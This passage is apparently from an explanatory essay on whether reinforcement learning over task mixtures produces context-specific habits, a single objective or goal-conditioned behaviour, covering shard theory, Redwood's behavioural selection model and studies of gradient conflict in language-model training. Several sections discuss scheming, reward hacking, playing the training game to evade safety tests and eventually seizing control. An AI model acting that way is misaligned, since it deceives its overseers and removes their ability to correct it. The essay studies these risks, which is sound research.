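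"Scoring well" could also describe several objectives, because reward could mean the number stored in Magma's data centre, the number that certain people enter, or those people's belief that Alex is doing a good job. These usually coincide in training but can differ afterwards. Cotra thinks that pursuing any of them would eventually lead a sufficiently powerful Alex to seize control.

She finds it very plausible that Alex would not care about reward as such but would have several motives that its training history shaped in complicated ways. Many long-term motives would give it the same reason to play along in training. Her essay therefore makes a stronger case for uniform behaviour during training than for a single objective behind it.

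### From habits to a general goal

Thane Ruthenis accepts much of shard theory's account of early training but argues that the state it describes does not last. His *Value Formation* uses a simple model to trace how an agent develops from a bundle of heuristics into a superintelligent mesa-optimiser. In the discussion that followed, he illustrated the process with a person camping in a forest who becomes alert when she hears crunching sounds at night.

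At first she does not know why she reacts. On reflection, she notices the habit and turns it into an explicit rule to beware of such sounds after dark. She then concludes that the rule's purpose is to protect her from predators. This lets her take precautions that the habit did not include, such as watching for movement in the grass or camping away from a noisy waterfall. She can also treat "avoid ambush" and "escape from fights you cannot win" as clues to a broader goal, perhaps avoiding death. Ruthenis expects a capable agent to keep merging its rules and goals in this way until no more can be merged.

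He assumes that the agent has a general-purpose planner that can study the agent's own habits, and that explicit goals work better than habits in unfamiliar situations. In his example, someone who dislikes spiders bets that she can spend a night in a haunted house. She never pictures the house in detail, so her dislike has no effect until she wakes with a spider on her nose. If she knew that she wanted to avoid spiders, she could check the plan beforehand. If training keeps presenting new situations, it will reward this kind of planning and give the planner more control. He concludes that control passes from the separate habits to a unified goal.

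Ruthenis adds that an agent that pursued reward directly could build whatever habits its environment required and, given time to do so, would score at least as well as an agent with only those habits. He does not think training can easily give a network such a goal, so he expects it to produce a planner that infers a goal from habits built by past rewards. The inferred goal would resemble the reward without matching it. The agent would still use its habits to respond quickly in familiar settings, and would use the unified goal to make long-range plans and to act in unfamiliar settings.

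*Value systematization* gives a related account and compares values with beliefs. Evolutionary theory, for instance, explained most animal behaviour as traits that increased genetic fitness. The comparison is limited because evidence can show that a general theory is true, but no similar evidence would require an agent that likes diamonds and ice cream to find one value underlying both. Ruthenis accepts that some goals will not merge, and expects the agent to settle on a rate of exchange between them and pursue a weighted sum. That would still be a unified objective, but it could be very complicated.

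His critics question the idea of a planner. One of them argues that a language model has no separate planner, because planning consists of the same circuits producing text, reading it back and producing more. On this view, noticing that a plan involves spiders has no effect unless a learned tendency rejects such plans, and that tendency is the original shard.

Ruthenis answers that people can plan for urges they do not currently feel. Someone with nausea may order a cake for next week because she knows she will want it then. He takes this as a sign of a higher-level system that plans around a model of the agent's habits, though he is not sure how it works or why it forms. He allows that this system might be a shard or a group of shards, so the two sides mainly disagree about how much control it would gain.

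The same critic doubts that many children who learn to be kind and not to kill give up those values when they later adopt a moral theory. Ruthenis replies that most people do not take their theories very seriously, and that a superintelligence would. If he is right, the fact that people keep separate values is weak evidence about a superintelligence, but people are also his main example of a moral theory replacing such values.

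For a language model, the account also requires that reflection have a lasting effect. A model that gives a short answer to a quiz question has little opportunity to examine its habits. If it reaches a general principle during a long task, the principle is lost when the conversation ends, unless the system stores it or a later update strengthens the computations that produced it. Ruthenis's argument gives reason to expect such an update only where the principle improves the score.

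### Soares on narrow training

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that developers could use shard theory to give a system a value of their choice. He was replying to Turner's proposal for training an AI to value diamonds. Soares argues that training only on diamonds produces an unintelligent robot that steers towards them, because the tasks never require much thought. If developers add environments that do require thought, the rewards will also strengthen other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently.

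Even the interest in diamonds would probably split into separate desires for glittering things, for stones cut in certain ways and for being near diamonds. Once the system could reflect, it would have to resolve the conflicts among all these goals, and Soares sees no reason for "maximise diamond" to win. The strongest impulse may lose, as when people who enjoy mocking a rival group but feel slightly uneasy about it side with the unease after thinking it over.

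His reply applies better to an agent that learns everything from reward than to a language model, which gains much of its ability by predicting text. Developers can give such a model narrow training once it is capable. The difficulty arises again when they rely on RL over a wide mixture of tasks to make the model think better, as they now commonly do. Even then, if he is right, broad training first produces many goals, and any unity comes later, through reflection whose outcome is hard to foresee.

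### Behaviour outside the mixture

An agent with a single objective should stay competent and consistent on new inputs, even if the objective is wrong. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In new mazes where the doors are blue and other objects are red, an agent with one goal might always go to the door, or always go to something red, whereas a bundle of shards would be less consistent.

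The candidates for the single objective also predict different behaviour. When the pupil asks why the answer on the worksheet is 12, a system whose objective is a high score should base its reply on who is likely to grade it. Evidence that an automatic checker will reward a bare number should move it towards "12". A change of wording that reveals nothing about the grader should make no difference, whereas on the shard account the wording itself can affect the reply. A system whose habits had merged into the goal of helping people learn would explain percentages whoever was grading.

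A sentence about an automatic checker could also act as a context cue if the quiz prompts contained similar sentences. Researchers would therefore have to convey the same information in ways that training never used, for instance by giving the system documents from which it must infer how its reply will be scored. Good behaviour in ordinary safety tests would not settle the question because, as Cotra notes, a model that plays the training game would pass those tests too, and developers cannot safely give it a real opportunity to take control.

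Ruthenis's account also predicts that when a message triggers two conflicting habits, a system with a general planner should answer more consistently across different wordings if it has time to reflect. He expects habits to survive on familiar tasks, so context-specific behaviour there is not evidence against his view. A fair test needs unfamiliar tasks and a system that can examine its own habits.

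## Views between the two

Two other positions combine parts of both views. The first is that good performance in training doesn't settle the question, because quite different motives can produce the same rewarded behaviour. The second is that training builds general abilities and the prompt supplies the aim.

### Different motives, same score

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed the behavioural selection model in December 2025. In their model, a network contains many cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence its actions. As in shard theory, a pattern gains influence when training rewards the behaviour it causes.

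To predict which patterns will win, they draw a causal graph of what an action in training can bring about. For a programming task, the main path looks roughly like this:

action → tests pass → reward → reinforcement → influence in deployment → long-term consequences

A pattern has influence in deployment if it still shapes behaviour once people are using the finished system. The model favours patterns whose actions do most to secure that influence. *Fitness-Seekers* (Mallen, Redwood Research, January 2026) sorts these patterns into three families. Fitness-seekers want influence in deployment itself, or something that leads almost directly to it, such as reward. Schemers seek influence as a means to a more distant goal, such as power years later. Kludges combine narrower motives, such as getting a failing test to pass or pleasing a user, that together happen to produce the best-scoring behaviour.

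Suppose a faulty test expects a program to return 13 as 15% of 80. A reward-seeker makes the program return 13 because that will score. A schemer does the same to keep training from changing its goal before it has more power. A kludge does it because it copies the expected value out of habit whenever a test fails. All three get full marks, and each update strengthens the motive already there. This equivalence assumes a single best behaviour. If several responses tied for the top score, different motives could favour different ones, and behaviour in training would give some clue to the motive.

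Selection comes from developers' choices about which models to release as well as from reward. Mallen describes an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer a model full control over its own weights and training inside an isolated container. A reward-seeker should set its reward to the maximum, even though the developers may then refuse to deploy it. A model that wants to be deployed should decline the offer. The test works only if the model believes the offer, and Mallen thinks it may well not. He also warns that developers who keep discarding models that fail could end up with one that hides its motives.

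A reward-seeker's objective looks unified because it seeks reward for the current episode in every context, but two copies of the model in different episodes seek different rewards. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* gives the example of one copy reporting another's misconduct to earn a reward. Mallen also considers systems in which each action seeks only the rewards that will reinforce that action. If the only reward comes at the end of an episode, such a system behaves just like an ordinary reward-seeker.

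### What could break the tie

If selection cannot separate the three families, other features of training must do so, and one of these is simplicity. A fitness-seeker or a schemer has a single goal, which training can reinforce on every task, whereas it can reinforce each part of a kludge only on some tasks. Joe Carlsmith's *Simplicity arguments for scheming* cites evidence that randomly initialised networks are more likely to compute simple functions than complicated ones, though Carlsmith says he has not examined this evidence in any depth.

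A critic in the comments on *Fitness-Seekers* doubts that the single goal saves much. Wanting to do well on evaluations is a very small part of knowing how to do well on them. A rough calculation makes the point. Let a kludge use m bits to store a motive for each of K kinds of task. Let a fitness-seeker use s bits for its goal, plus d bits per kind of task to represent what earns a high score there. The fitness-seeker is more compact only if

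s + K·d < K·m.

With invented values of s = 60, m = 20 and d = 14, the single goal becomes more compact once there are more than ten kinds of task. If d equals m, it never does. Adding tasks to the mixture therefore favors the single goal only if storing what graders want on each task takes less space than storing a ready-made motive for it.

Pressure to reason quickly and briefly makes schemers less likely, because a schemer has to work out that scoring well serves its long-term goal and stay ready to stop if that changes. Mallen suggests that training might gradually remove this extra reasoning, since it never improves the score, and turn the schemer into a fitness-seeker. Because computation is limited, he also doubts that a system would pursue a separate goal for each action when an action is a single token.

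Some researchers argue that schemers are more likely because almost any long-term goal would give a system a reason to score well. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* disputes this. The number of goals that would produce scheming matters only if training has a comparable chance of reaching each one, and pretraining makes some far easier to reach than others. A model that has read a great deal about helpful assistants has already learned how they behave when RL begins. *What goals will AIs have?* raises the possibility that the result of training depends on which goals pretraining made likely.

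The same essay describes two ways a system could combine goals. In a weighted compromise, it pursues several goals at once and trades them off. In an if-else compromise, it pursues one goal under some condition and another otherwise. Only the if-else compromise is context-specific in the sense used here, and it could explain conditional misalignment, in which a model misbehaves only when it sees certain cues.

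Mallen has since said that the model's most important omission, which Oliver Habryka had pointed out, is the effect of reflection and deliberation. He thinks these might be the main cause of an AI system's motives. He also expects culture to matter once systems can share memories and stay coherent for long enough, as it does for people, whose motives come from much more than natural selection. The original model is therefore better suited to the end of training than to a long deployment.

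As Turner argues, reward hacking alone does not reveal a motive. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current models' reward hacking is still somewhat incoherent but looks increasingly like fitness-seeking. A collection of context-specific policies would be less likely to produce a competent new hack in a setting unlike anything in training, so new hacks are better evidence of a general motive than frequent repetition of old ones.

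### Shared abilities with an aim from outside

A goal-conditioned policy takes the goal as an input. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) traces the idea to Leslie Kaelbling's work in 1993 and writes the policy as π(a | o, g), the probability of action a given an observation o and a goal g. In the usual set-up, described in *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025), each episode begins with a goal drawn at random, and the reward depends on that goal. Training maximises the average reward over goals, just as the joint objective for a mixture averages over tasks. Because a goal describes an intended outcome, it can specify one that never came up in training, such as "land in Lisbon before noon on Friday", whereas a task label such as "task 7" can only refer to something the agent has already learned.

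The goal can also change partway through a job. In *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a language model writes a series of goals in ordinary words, and a policy chooses its actions from the current situation and the latest goal. A chat model has no separate slot for the goal and must infer it from the prompt. If q(g | x) is the probability it gives to goal g after reading prompt x, then

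π(y | x) = Σ_g q(g | x) · π(y | x, g).

A bundle of subpolicies and a goal-conditioned network have equations of the same form, but the bundle has a separately learned behaviour for each context, while the network uses the same computations for every goal g.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book the cheapest flight to Lisbon, and then to fix a program that sorts invoices incorrectly. A goal-conditioned assistant uses many of the same skills for both, such as searching, comparing a result with a target and checking its work. Once it has booked the flight, cheap fares no longer affect what it does. An assistant whose one objective is a high score treats both jobs as ways to get that score, and puts less effort into the program if it learns that nobody will check it. An assistant with separate policies has one set of habits for travel sites and another for code.

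The contrast would be sharper if the faulty program in the second job were the airline's own booking software, with a screen full of fares and departure times. The assistant with separate policies might start comparing flights, out of habit from travel sites, while the goal-conditioned one would look for the bug. Another useful test is to ask for the *most* expensive flight. A general ability to search should work as well for this as for finding the cheapest, but a habit of picking low fares would get in the way.

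"Do whatever the prompt asks" could also count as a single objective. An agent with this objective differs from a purely goal-conditioned policy in having a preference about which goals it receives. It has a reason to steer its user towards easy instructions, because it is more likely to succeed at them. The goal-conditioned policy has no such reason, because it has no aim until the prompt supplies one.

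### Why training might make preferences conditional

An online *FAQ* on "goal agnosticism" argues that broad training would produce preferences that depend on context. It calls a system goal-agnostic if, among other things, the system has no preferences about the outside world that hold regardless of its input. For example, a network might learn to predict the moves of two players, one of chess and one of antichess, in which players try to lose their pieces. Training would weaken a preference for losing pieces in chess games, where it makes the predictions worse, and strengthen it in antichess games, so the network would end up with preferences that depend on the game. Each additional player or kind of text leaves fewer preferences that could apply to every example.

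The argument rules out only preferences that sometimes make the network less accurate. A preference that never changed a prediction in training could survive. The *FAQ* also limits the argument to prediction, where every token has its own target. RL with one reward for a whole episode could more easily produce a preference for high total reward, and fine-tuning may make some of an assistant's values independent of the prompt.

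The *FAQ* also expresses strong doubt that training would tend to produce a general optimiser with a goal that anyone can swap. It predicts that behaviour far outside the training data would become increasingly noisy, with patches that resemble different agents and no reason for those agents to share a goal. This prediction about new inputs is closer to shard theory than to a policy that competently pursues whatever goal it receives.

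### Watching a coding model read its goal

*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence for the goal-conditioned view. The researchers asked a coding model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, to program lists of two to four operations in order, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. They found 122 attention heads, the parts of a network that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, that carried the next operation. When they copied the output of these heads from a Python task into a C++ one, the model wrote the Python task's operation in C++ up to 96% of the time, so the heads conveyed which operation to program rather than the particular code.

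In another test, two prompts shared their first operations but differed in the next one. The researchers filled in the shared operations, then made a larger set of 250 heads read the internal record of the other prompt's task list from that point on. The model wrote the other prompt's next operation about 94% of the time. Sen Sharma and colleagues conclude that the model keeps rereading the task, compares it with the code so far and works out what remains, rather than storing a goal and carrying it forward. Transplanting the heads' record of progress had a weaker effect. The predicted operation appeared 57% of the time, against about 3% for randomly chosen heads.

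This is consistent with a system that gets its objective from the context, at least for short operations that the prompt spells out. The evidence that the same heads serve other domains is weaker. A probe built on them correctly identified the hidden rule in word puzzles (antonyms, for example) 36% of the time on average across 39 tasks, and less than 20% of the time for some translation tasks. The experiment also doesn't rule out a further objective, such as getting reward, because a system with that objective would also have to use the prompt to work out what earns reward.

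Prompts also compete with other sources of goals. *Seven sources of goals in LLM agents* lists pretraining, fine-tuning and the model's own chain of reasoning among them. It observes that models have mostly followed their prompts so far, but attributes this partly to fairly mild fine-tuning. Heavier RL could strengthen goals that the prompt does not supply.

### Where the four views part

On familiar prompts, the four views predict nearly the same behaviour. The table uses a high score as the example of a single objective. The behavioural selection model does not specify one motive, so several of its predictions depend on which motive training produced.

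| View | Familiar context | Ambiguous context | Wholly new context | Long task that crosses several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-triggered behaviours | The behaviour that earned reward there | Depends on which cues are stronger; rewording can flip it | Habits weaken and behaviour becomes inconsistent | Priorities shift as the cues change |
| One objective (a high score) | Whatever scores well | Follows evidence about the grader; harmless rewording makes no difference | Competent pursuit of a high score | Trades the parts off to raise the total score |
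| Behavioural selection | The behaviour that training selected, whatever the motive | A kludge follows cues; a fitness-seeker follows the likely score | Depends on the motive, which training scores cannot reveal | Same as in a new context, and reflection may change the motive |
| Goal-conditioned policy | What the prompt asks | Follows the likeliest reading of the request; clarifying the goal settles it | Applies general skills to the stated goal; unpredictable if there is none | Switches aim with each instruction and drops the old one |

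## Do the tasks in a mixture pull the weights apart?

The four views predict nearly the same behaviour on familiar prompts, so evidence about the training process may help to choose between them. Every task in a mixture updates the same weights. If those updates often conflict, a network could do better by handling the tasks with separate mechanisms, and context-specific behaviours would be easier to learn. If the updates mostly help each other, a shared method has the advantage.

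### When a step for one task harms another

A task's loss is a number that falls as the network gets better at the task. In RL, it falls as the expected reward rises. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased, so training takes a small step of size η in the opposite direction. A step that follows task i's gradient, gᵢ, changes the loss on task j by approximately

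ΔLⱼ ≈ −η · ⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩.

If the inner product is negative, the step that helps task i makes task j worse, and the two gradients conflict.

A well-known remedy is PCGrad, a form of "gradient surgery" that Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed. When two gradients conflict, PCGrad replaces gᵢ with

gᵢ − (⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩ / ‖gⱼ‖²) · gⱼ,

which is the part of gᵢ at right angles to gⱼ. It does the same to gⱼ and adds the results.

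Suppose a network has only two weights, and two tasks have gradients g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−3, 4). Their inner product is −3, so they conflict. The projection turns g₁ into (0.64, 0.48) and g₂ into (0, 4).

| Update follows | Change in loss 1 | Change in loss 2 | Change in total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, (−2, 4) | +2η | −22η | −20η |
| Projected sum, (0.64, 4.48) | −0.64η | −16η | −16.64η |

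The plain sum harms task 1 because the gradient for task 2 is five times as long. The projected sum helps both tasks, but it lowers the total loss by less. For a very small step, the plain sum is always the steepest way to reduce the total loss.

Yu and colleagues therefore expect trouble from conflict when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the loss curves sharply upwards along the step, but not from conflict alone. Under these conditions, a step of realistic size helps the dominant task less than its gradient predicts and hurts the other task more. They prove that surgery gives a lower total loss under certain conditions of this kind. The example above just misses those conditions because its projected step is about 1% longer than the plain one, and they require it to be shorter. In their experiments, surgery improved results on one set of RL problems by more than 30 percentage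 points.

Conflict can even be a sign that training has finished. At a minimum of L₁ + L₂, the two gradients add to zero, so either both are zero or they point in exactly opposite directions. In the quiz-and-tutoring mixture, for example, no setting of the weights can satisfy both graders once the line that marks the quiz prompts is removed. Giving each task its own weights could therefore reduce conflict caused by sharing weights, but not conflict caused by prompts that don't indicate which task they belong to.

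### Separate copies or a plain sum

Gradient surgery changes the update but leaves the tasks sharing the same weights. *RECON* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) tracked the angles between task gradients on several image benchmarks and found that surgery made conflicts only slightly rarer in some cases and more common in others. The paper's method, also called Recon, trains a network for a while and counts how often task gradients strongly oppose each other in each layer. It then gives every task its own copy of the layers with the most conflicts and trains the new network from scratch.

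On a benchmark with two image-classification tasks, joint training reached accuracies of 97.4% and 88.8%, compared with 98.4% and 89.6% for two separate networks. Recon reached 98.1% and 89.3%, recovering much of the loss on both tasks. It made the joint model 1.4% larger, whereas using two separate networks doubled the size. On CelebA, where the tasks are to predict 40 attributes of a face, joint training already had a slightly lower error than separate networks (8.33% against 8.38%), and Recon reduced it to 8.22%.

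These results suggest that separating a small part of the network by task can relieve much of the conflict. However, Recon relies on a designer who labels the tasks and gives each one its own layers. A language model has no such labels and would have to learn to recognise the task from the prompt.

Other researchers doubt that conflict explains much of the poor performance. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, compared PCGrad and similar methods with an equally weighted sum of the losses. They also used ordinary regularisation, such as early stopping, to keep the networks from fitting their training data too closely. No specialised method consistently beat the plain sum on popular image and RL benchmarks. Kurin and colleagues suggest that surgery may work partly because it acts as regularisation. They also note that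 several earlier papers reported results on validation data, which makes overfitting easier, instead of on fresh test data.

In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion from large experiments on language and vision. The specialised methods did no better than the ordinary approach of training on a weighted sum of the task losses, in which researchers adjust how much each task's loss counts.

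Both studies show that removing gradient conflict by surgery often does no better than simpler changes to training. Gradients may still conflict, but this is weaker evidence that tasks need separate machinery than the early successes of surgery suggested.

### What mixing costs a language model

In 2026, several groups studied this question for RL on language models and got conflicting results. Cai and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on roughly 8,500 mathematics prompts and 7,500 chat prompts. They compared mixed training with two experts, each trained on only one domain. They also tried a version of PCGrad that applies the projection separately to each module, such as an attention block, so that a conflict in one module does not alter the whole update.

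| Training | Mathematics average | Chat average |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 61.3 | 3.3 |
| Chat only | 54.8 | 47.9 |
| Both, plain mixing | 58.9 | 38.0 |
| Both, with modular surgery | 60.0 | 50.6 |

Plain mixing scored below the relevant expert in both domains. Making mathematics 90% of the mixture raised the mathematics score, but it stayed below the mathematics expert's, so the proportions of the mixture alone do not explain the gap.

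Nearly all of the mixed model's shortfall in chat comes from one of three benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares each response with one from GPT-4, the mixed model won 26.2% of the time and the chat expert won 57.2%. The mixed model scored slightly higher than the expert on WildBench, another test of conversation (47.1 against 44.7), and slightly lower on creative writing (40.7 against 41.7). This pattern looks more like a change in how the model answers certain prompts than a general loss of conversational ability, though Cai and colleagues did not test that explanation.

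How much mixing hurt performance also depended on what else was in the mixture. With instruction following added as a third domain, plain mixing on Qwen scored 49.3 in chat, higher than the chat expert. Its overall average was 44.6, almost the same as the 45.0 with modular surgery. On Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, surgery still did clearly better than plain mixing with three domains (32.6 against 27.3).

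Training on one domain after another could do far more damage than mixing them. When Qwen learned mathematics, then chat, then instruction following, its mathematics score ended at 0.9. When chat came first and mathematics second, it ended at 59.9. The near-zero score may reflect a broken answer format more than lost mathematical skill. Cai and colleagues also found that mathematics training usually made the model's word choice less varied, while chat training made it more varied, so each stage changed the starting point for the next.

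*To Mix or To Merge* found much less interference. It fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, extensively before RL, then trained five experts (mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and tool use) for 400 steps each and one mixed model for 1,000 steps. The mixed model beat the mathematics expert on the AIME'24 competition (81.2 against 77.7) and the relevant experts on tests of instruction following and tool use. The coding expert stayed slightly ahead in coding, scoring 65.0 against 63.2 on one test and 58.9 against 56.6 on another.

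The mixed model averaged 61.2 over nine benchmarks, and a model that combined the five experts averaged 61.6. Mixed training used 58.3% of the GPU hours needed to train and combine the experts, partly because it took half as many training steps. When each expert trained for only 200 steps, to match the total for mixed training, the combined model averaged 57.0.

Similar averages can hide opposite effects on individual problems. The study compared the mixed model with the mathematics expert on the 30 problems of AIME'25, with 64 attempts at each. According to its text, mixing helped on 16 problems, hurt on 11 and made no difference on 3, but its per-problem scores give 12, 9 and 9. Four problems account for more than 80% of the total gain. On one of them, the success rate rose from 5% to 55%, while on another problem it fell from 81% to 58%. Without those four, the mixed model would have done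 worse than the expert on average. The result is compatible with little overall interference, but 30 problems are weak evidence that mixing improves mathematical ability in general.

A larger drop appeared in an ability that training did not reward directly. The researchers showed each model its own reasoning without the final answer and asked whether it was enough to support a correct answer. The mixed model averaged 58.1 on this test, compared with 83.3 for the model before RL and between 77.0 and 91.1 for the five experts. On instruction-following tasks it scored only 27.5. *To Mix or To Merge* treats this as a sign of interference, but part of the drop could come from the scoring, which counted any reply without a readable verdict as a negative one. Even so, mixing can damage an ability that developers may want while leaving benchmark scores intact.

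### Whether conflict predicts damage

If gradient conflict pushes a network towards separate machinery, it should also predict when one task will harm another. Lin, Wang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B (*One Step, One Lead*, 2026). They made one update on mathematics and then one on chat, and measured whether the chat update made a different set of mathematics responses less likely. They repeated the test with different prompts and responses.

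Alignment between the two gradients at the starting point predicted damage poorly. The gradients were aligned in 9 of the 16 runs reported in the main text, yet some of those 9 still had substantial damage. Across the 32 runs described in the appendix, the correlation between conflict and damage was −0.19, whereas a useful warning sign would have had a positive correlation. The interval includes zero, so the negative value is not evidence that conflict reduces damage.

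The result does not contradict the formula for ΔLⱼ, which describes a very small step straight down the gradient, with both losses measured at the same point. Lin and colleagues used AdamW, a standard training algorithm that rescales the change to each weight and carries over momentum from earlier steps. The mathematics update had also moved the weights before the chat update. These differences could explain why the raw gradients predicted so little, although the experiment did not separate their effects.

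Lin and colleagues propose to look at consecutive updates instead. For each token in a set of mathematics responses, let u be the change in its log-probability from the first update and d the change from the second. They measure

backtracking = the average of (−u) · d over all tokens, counting only tokens with u < 0 and d > 0.

If the mathematics update lowers a token's log-probability by 0.2 and the chat update raises it by 0.1, that token contributes 0.02. The correlation between backtracking and damage was 0.40 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.69).

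That correlation is stronger than the gradient measure's, but still modest. It may partly reflect the size of the chat update, since an update that changed the mathematics outputs more could increase both backtracking and damage. The test also covered only 2.5% of the model's weights, and it measured damage as a change in the probability of fixed responses, which does not necessarily mean more wrong answers.

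The same study independently tests modular surgery on a mixture of mathematics, code, instruction following and chat. The scores below are averages over the four domains, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 0.224 | 0.428 |
| Plain mixing | 0.351 | 0.430 |
| Plain mixing with a penalty for drift | 0.370 | 0.431 |
| Modular surgery | 0.327 | 0.456 |
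| Lin and colleagues' method | 0.374 | 0.482 |

Gradient surgery helped the larger model but hurt the smaller one, which scored 0.088 on code, compared with 0.212 under plain mixing. Lin and colleagues' method prioritises one domain at each step and discourages backtracking in that domain. On the smaller model it barely beat the ordinary penalty for drifting from a reference model, which fits Kurin and colleagues' argument about regularisation. On the larger model that penalty made almost no difference, so regularisation does not explain all the results. Plain mixing improved the larger model's mathematics and chat scores but lowered its code score from an initial 0.331 to 0.260.

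### Why the results differ

The three studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Domains | Source of reward | Model before RL | Effect of plain mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Mathematics and chat, later also instruction following | Rule-based checks, and a reward model for chat | Base models with 7–8 billion parameters | Below both experts with two domains |
| *To Mix or To Merge* | Mathematics, code, science, instruction following, tool use | Rule-based checks throughout | A 4-billion-parameter base model after 14 million fine-tuning examples | Scores near or above the experts', but worse checking of reasoning |
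| Lin and colleagues | Mathematics, code, instruction following, chat | In the two-update test, a checker for mathematics and a reward model for chat | Qwen3-4B for the comparison with single-domain training | Clear gaps in mathematics, chat and instruction following, and a smaller one in code |

Model size is an unlikely explanation. Lin and colleagues found clear gaps in a model about as large as the one in *To Mix or To Merge*, and the larger models Cai and colleagues used also lost performance.

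Open-ended chat is a more likely source of interference, since both studies that found substantial interference included it. A mathematics checker rewards one correct result, while a chat reward model responds to many features of an answer, including its style. Mathematics and chat training also have opposite effects on variety of wording, which may be how they interfere. Neither study changed the type of reward while keeping the domains fixed, so the role of reward type is still an inference. The Qwen result with three domains also complicates this explanation, since the chat deficit disappeared when instruction following was added to the mixture.

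Fine-tuning on examples from every domain before RL might also reduce conflicts between tasks, by teaching the model to recognise each kind of task and use the right format. *To Mix or To Merge* acknowledges that its fine-tuning may have made it easier for domains to help each other. But the Qwen3-4B model that Lin and colleagues used had also been post-trained, so prior fine-tuning does not guarantee that mixing will be harmless.

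A direct test would add chat to the five domains in *To Mix or To Merge*, with and without its fine-tuning stage, and compare each mixed model with its experts. Until someone runs that test, the safest reading is that interference depends on the mixture and on what researchers measure.

### Training experts apart and joining them

Some developers avoid joint RL by training a separate expert for each domain and then combining them into one model. *To Mix or To Merge* gives GLM-4.5 and MiMo-V2-Flash as examples, and lists DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 as models that learned different domains together. Yu and colleagues noted in 2020 that several multi-task RL methods already trained networks independently before distilling them into one, which gave up the efficiency that joint training should bring.

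The simplest way to combine experts is to merge their weights. If all the experts began from the same model, developers can calculate how each one's weights changed and add some combination of the changes to the original. In *To Mix or To Merge*, simply averaging the five experts gave a mean score of 53.7. Ties-merging, which discards small changes and resolves conflicts over whether a weight should rise or fall, gave 61.0. Opposing changes probably explain only part of this gap, since averaging also shrinks each expert's changes to a fifth of their size. Averaging worked less well for Cai and colleagues, whose merged mathematics and chat model scored 59.6 in mathematics but only 6.9 in chat.

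Distillation instead trains a student to reproduce the experts' behaviour. The best version in *To Mix or To Merge* trained the student on its own responses, with the expert for each domain as its teacher. This took about 1,450 GPU hours, in addition to nearly 15,800 for the experts. The distilled model scored only slightly higher than Ties-merging, but distillation lets developers adjust how much each teacher counts and when the student learns from it. The distilled model also preserved the ability to check reasoning, scoring 81.0 compared with 58.1 for the mixed model.

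Comparing the experts gives some evidence about whether different domains use different weights. RL changed roughly 30% of each expert's weights. In the layer that the researchers examined most closely, the weights changed in both of any two experts made up 45–48% of the weights changed in at least one of them, compared with 18% for random choices of the same size. Within this overlap, the changes pointed in mildly similar directions, more so among mathematics, coding and science than between those domains and the other two.

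This counts against the idea that each domain has its own block of weights. But the overlap was almost the same for every pair, regardless of how closely related their domains were, so it may partly reflect which weights are easy to change in this model. The study counted a weight as changed if it moved by more than 0.1% of its size, a threshold that small weights can pass more easily.

Distillation from domain experts trains one network to reproduce several policies, but the experts could all have the same goal. If five experts each gave whatever answer would score well, a student network could reproduce their answers by learning five sets of habits or by learning to seek a high score.

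### Separate machinery without separate aims

Tasks can conflict even when they serve one aim. A system whose only aim is a high score should give the quiz grader a bare number and the tutoring grader an explanation. At first, an update that shortens the quiz answers may also shorten the tutoring answers, and the gradients will conflict. Once the network learns to use the quiz's instruction "Answer with a number only", it can adjust the two lengths separately while keeping the same aim.

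Tasks with opposite aims can also produce gradients that agree. Suppose the goal of one task is to find the cheapest flight and the goal of another is to find the most expensive. Both require the network to read fares, match dates and compare prices. In an invented example with two weights, the first controls these shared skills and the second controls whether the network favours low or high fares. If the gradients are (3, 1) and (3, −1), their inner product is 9 − 1 = 8, so the tasks appear aligned. Once the network has learned the shared skills, the gradients might shrink to (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), with an inner product of −0.75. The gradients now conflict, although the goals of the tasks have not changed.

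Sustained conflict between tasks can therefore favor separate computations, provided that the task can be identified from the prompt. A network that uses different computations where the tasks conflict can reach a lower total loss than one that uses the same computations for both. Recon's results suggest that the necessary separation may be small. A few components might detect a context cue and select a style of answer, while all tasks share the rest of the network.

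All four views allow for components of this kind. A bundle of shards needs them to activate the right habit, a reward-seeker to work out what its grader rewards, and a goal-conditioned policy to identify the user's request. Gradients measure how changes in the weights would affect performance on the training tasks, and systems with different aims can perform equally well on those tasks.

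## Are different tasks carried by separate parts of the network?

Gradient conflict can push a network towards separate components, but researchers have to examine the trained network to find out whether it developed any. They disable part of the network and measure which tasks it then performs worse on. A network has functional modularity if different tasks depend on parts that researchers can disable separately.

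### Disabling one task and sparing the other

Ablation means disabling part of a network, usually by setting some of its weights or activity to zero. A single ablation can mislead about whether two tasks use separate parts. If removing some neurons ruins a model's mathematics but leaves its chat intact, mathematics may just be more fragile than chat. Neuroscientists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs task A but spares task B, while damage to another region does the reverse.

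Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, express this as an index. Each ablation has a target task, and the index compares the drop in accuracy on that task with the drop on the other one:

index = smaller of the two intended drops − larger of the two side effects,

with negative values counted as zero. In one of their experiments, small networks saw noisy motion and noisy colour at the same time, and a context cue told them which to report. The researchers divided the activity into a part for motion, a part for colour and a remainder:

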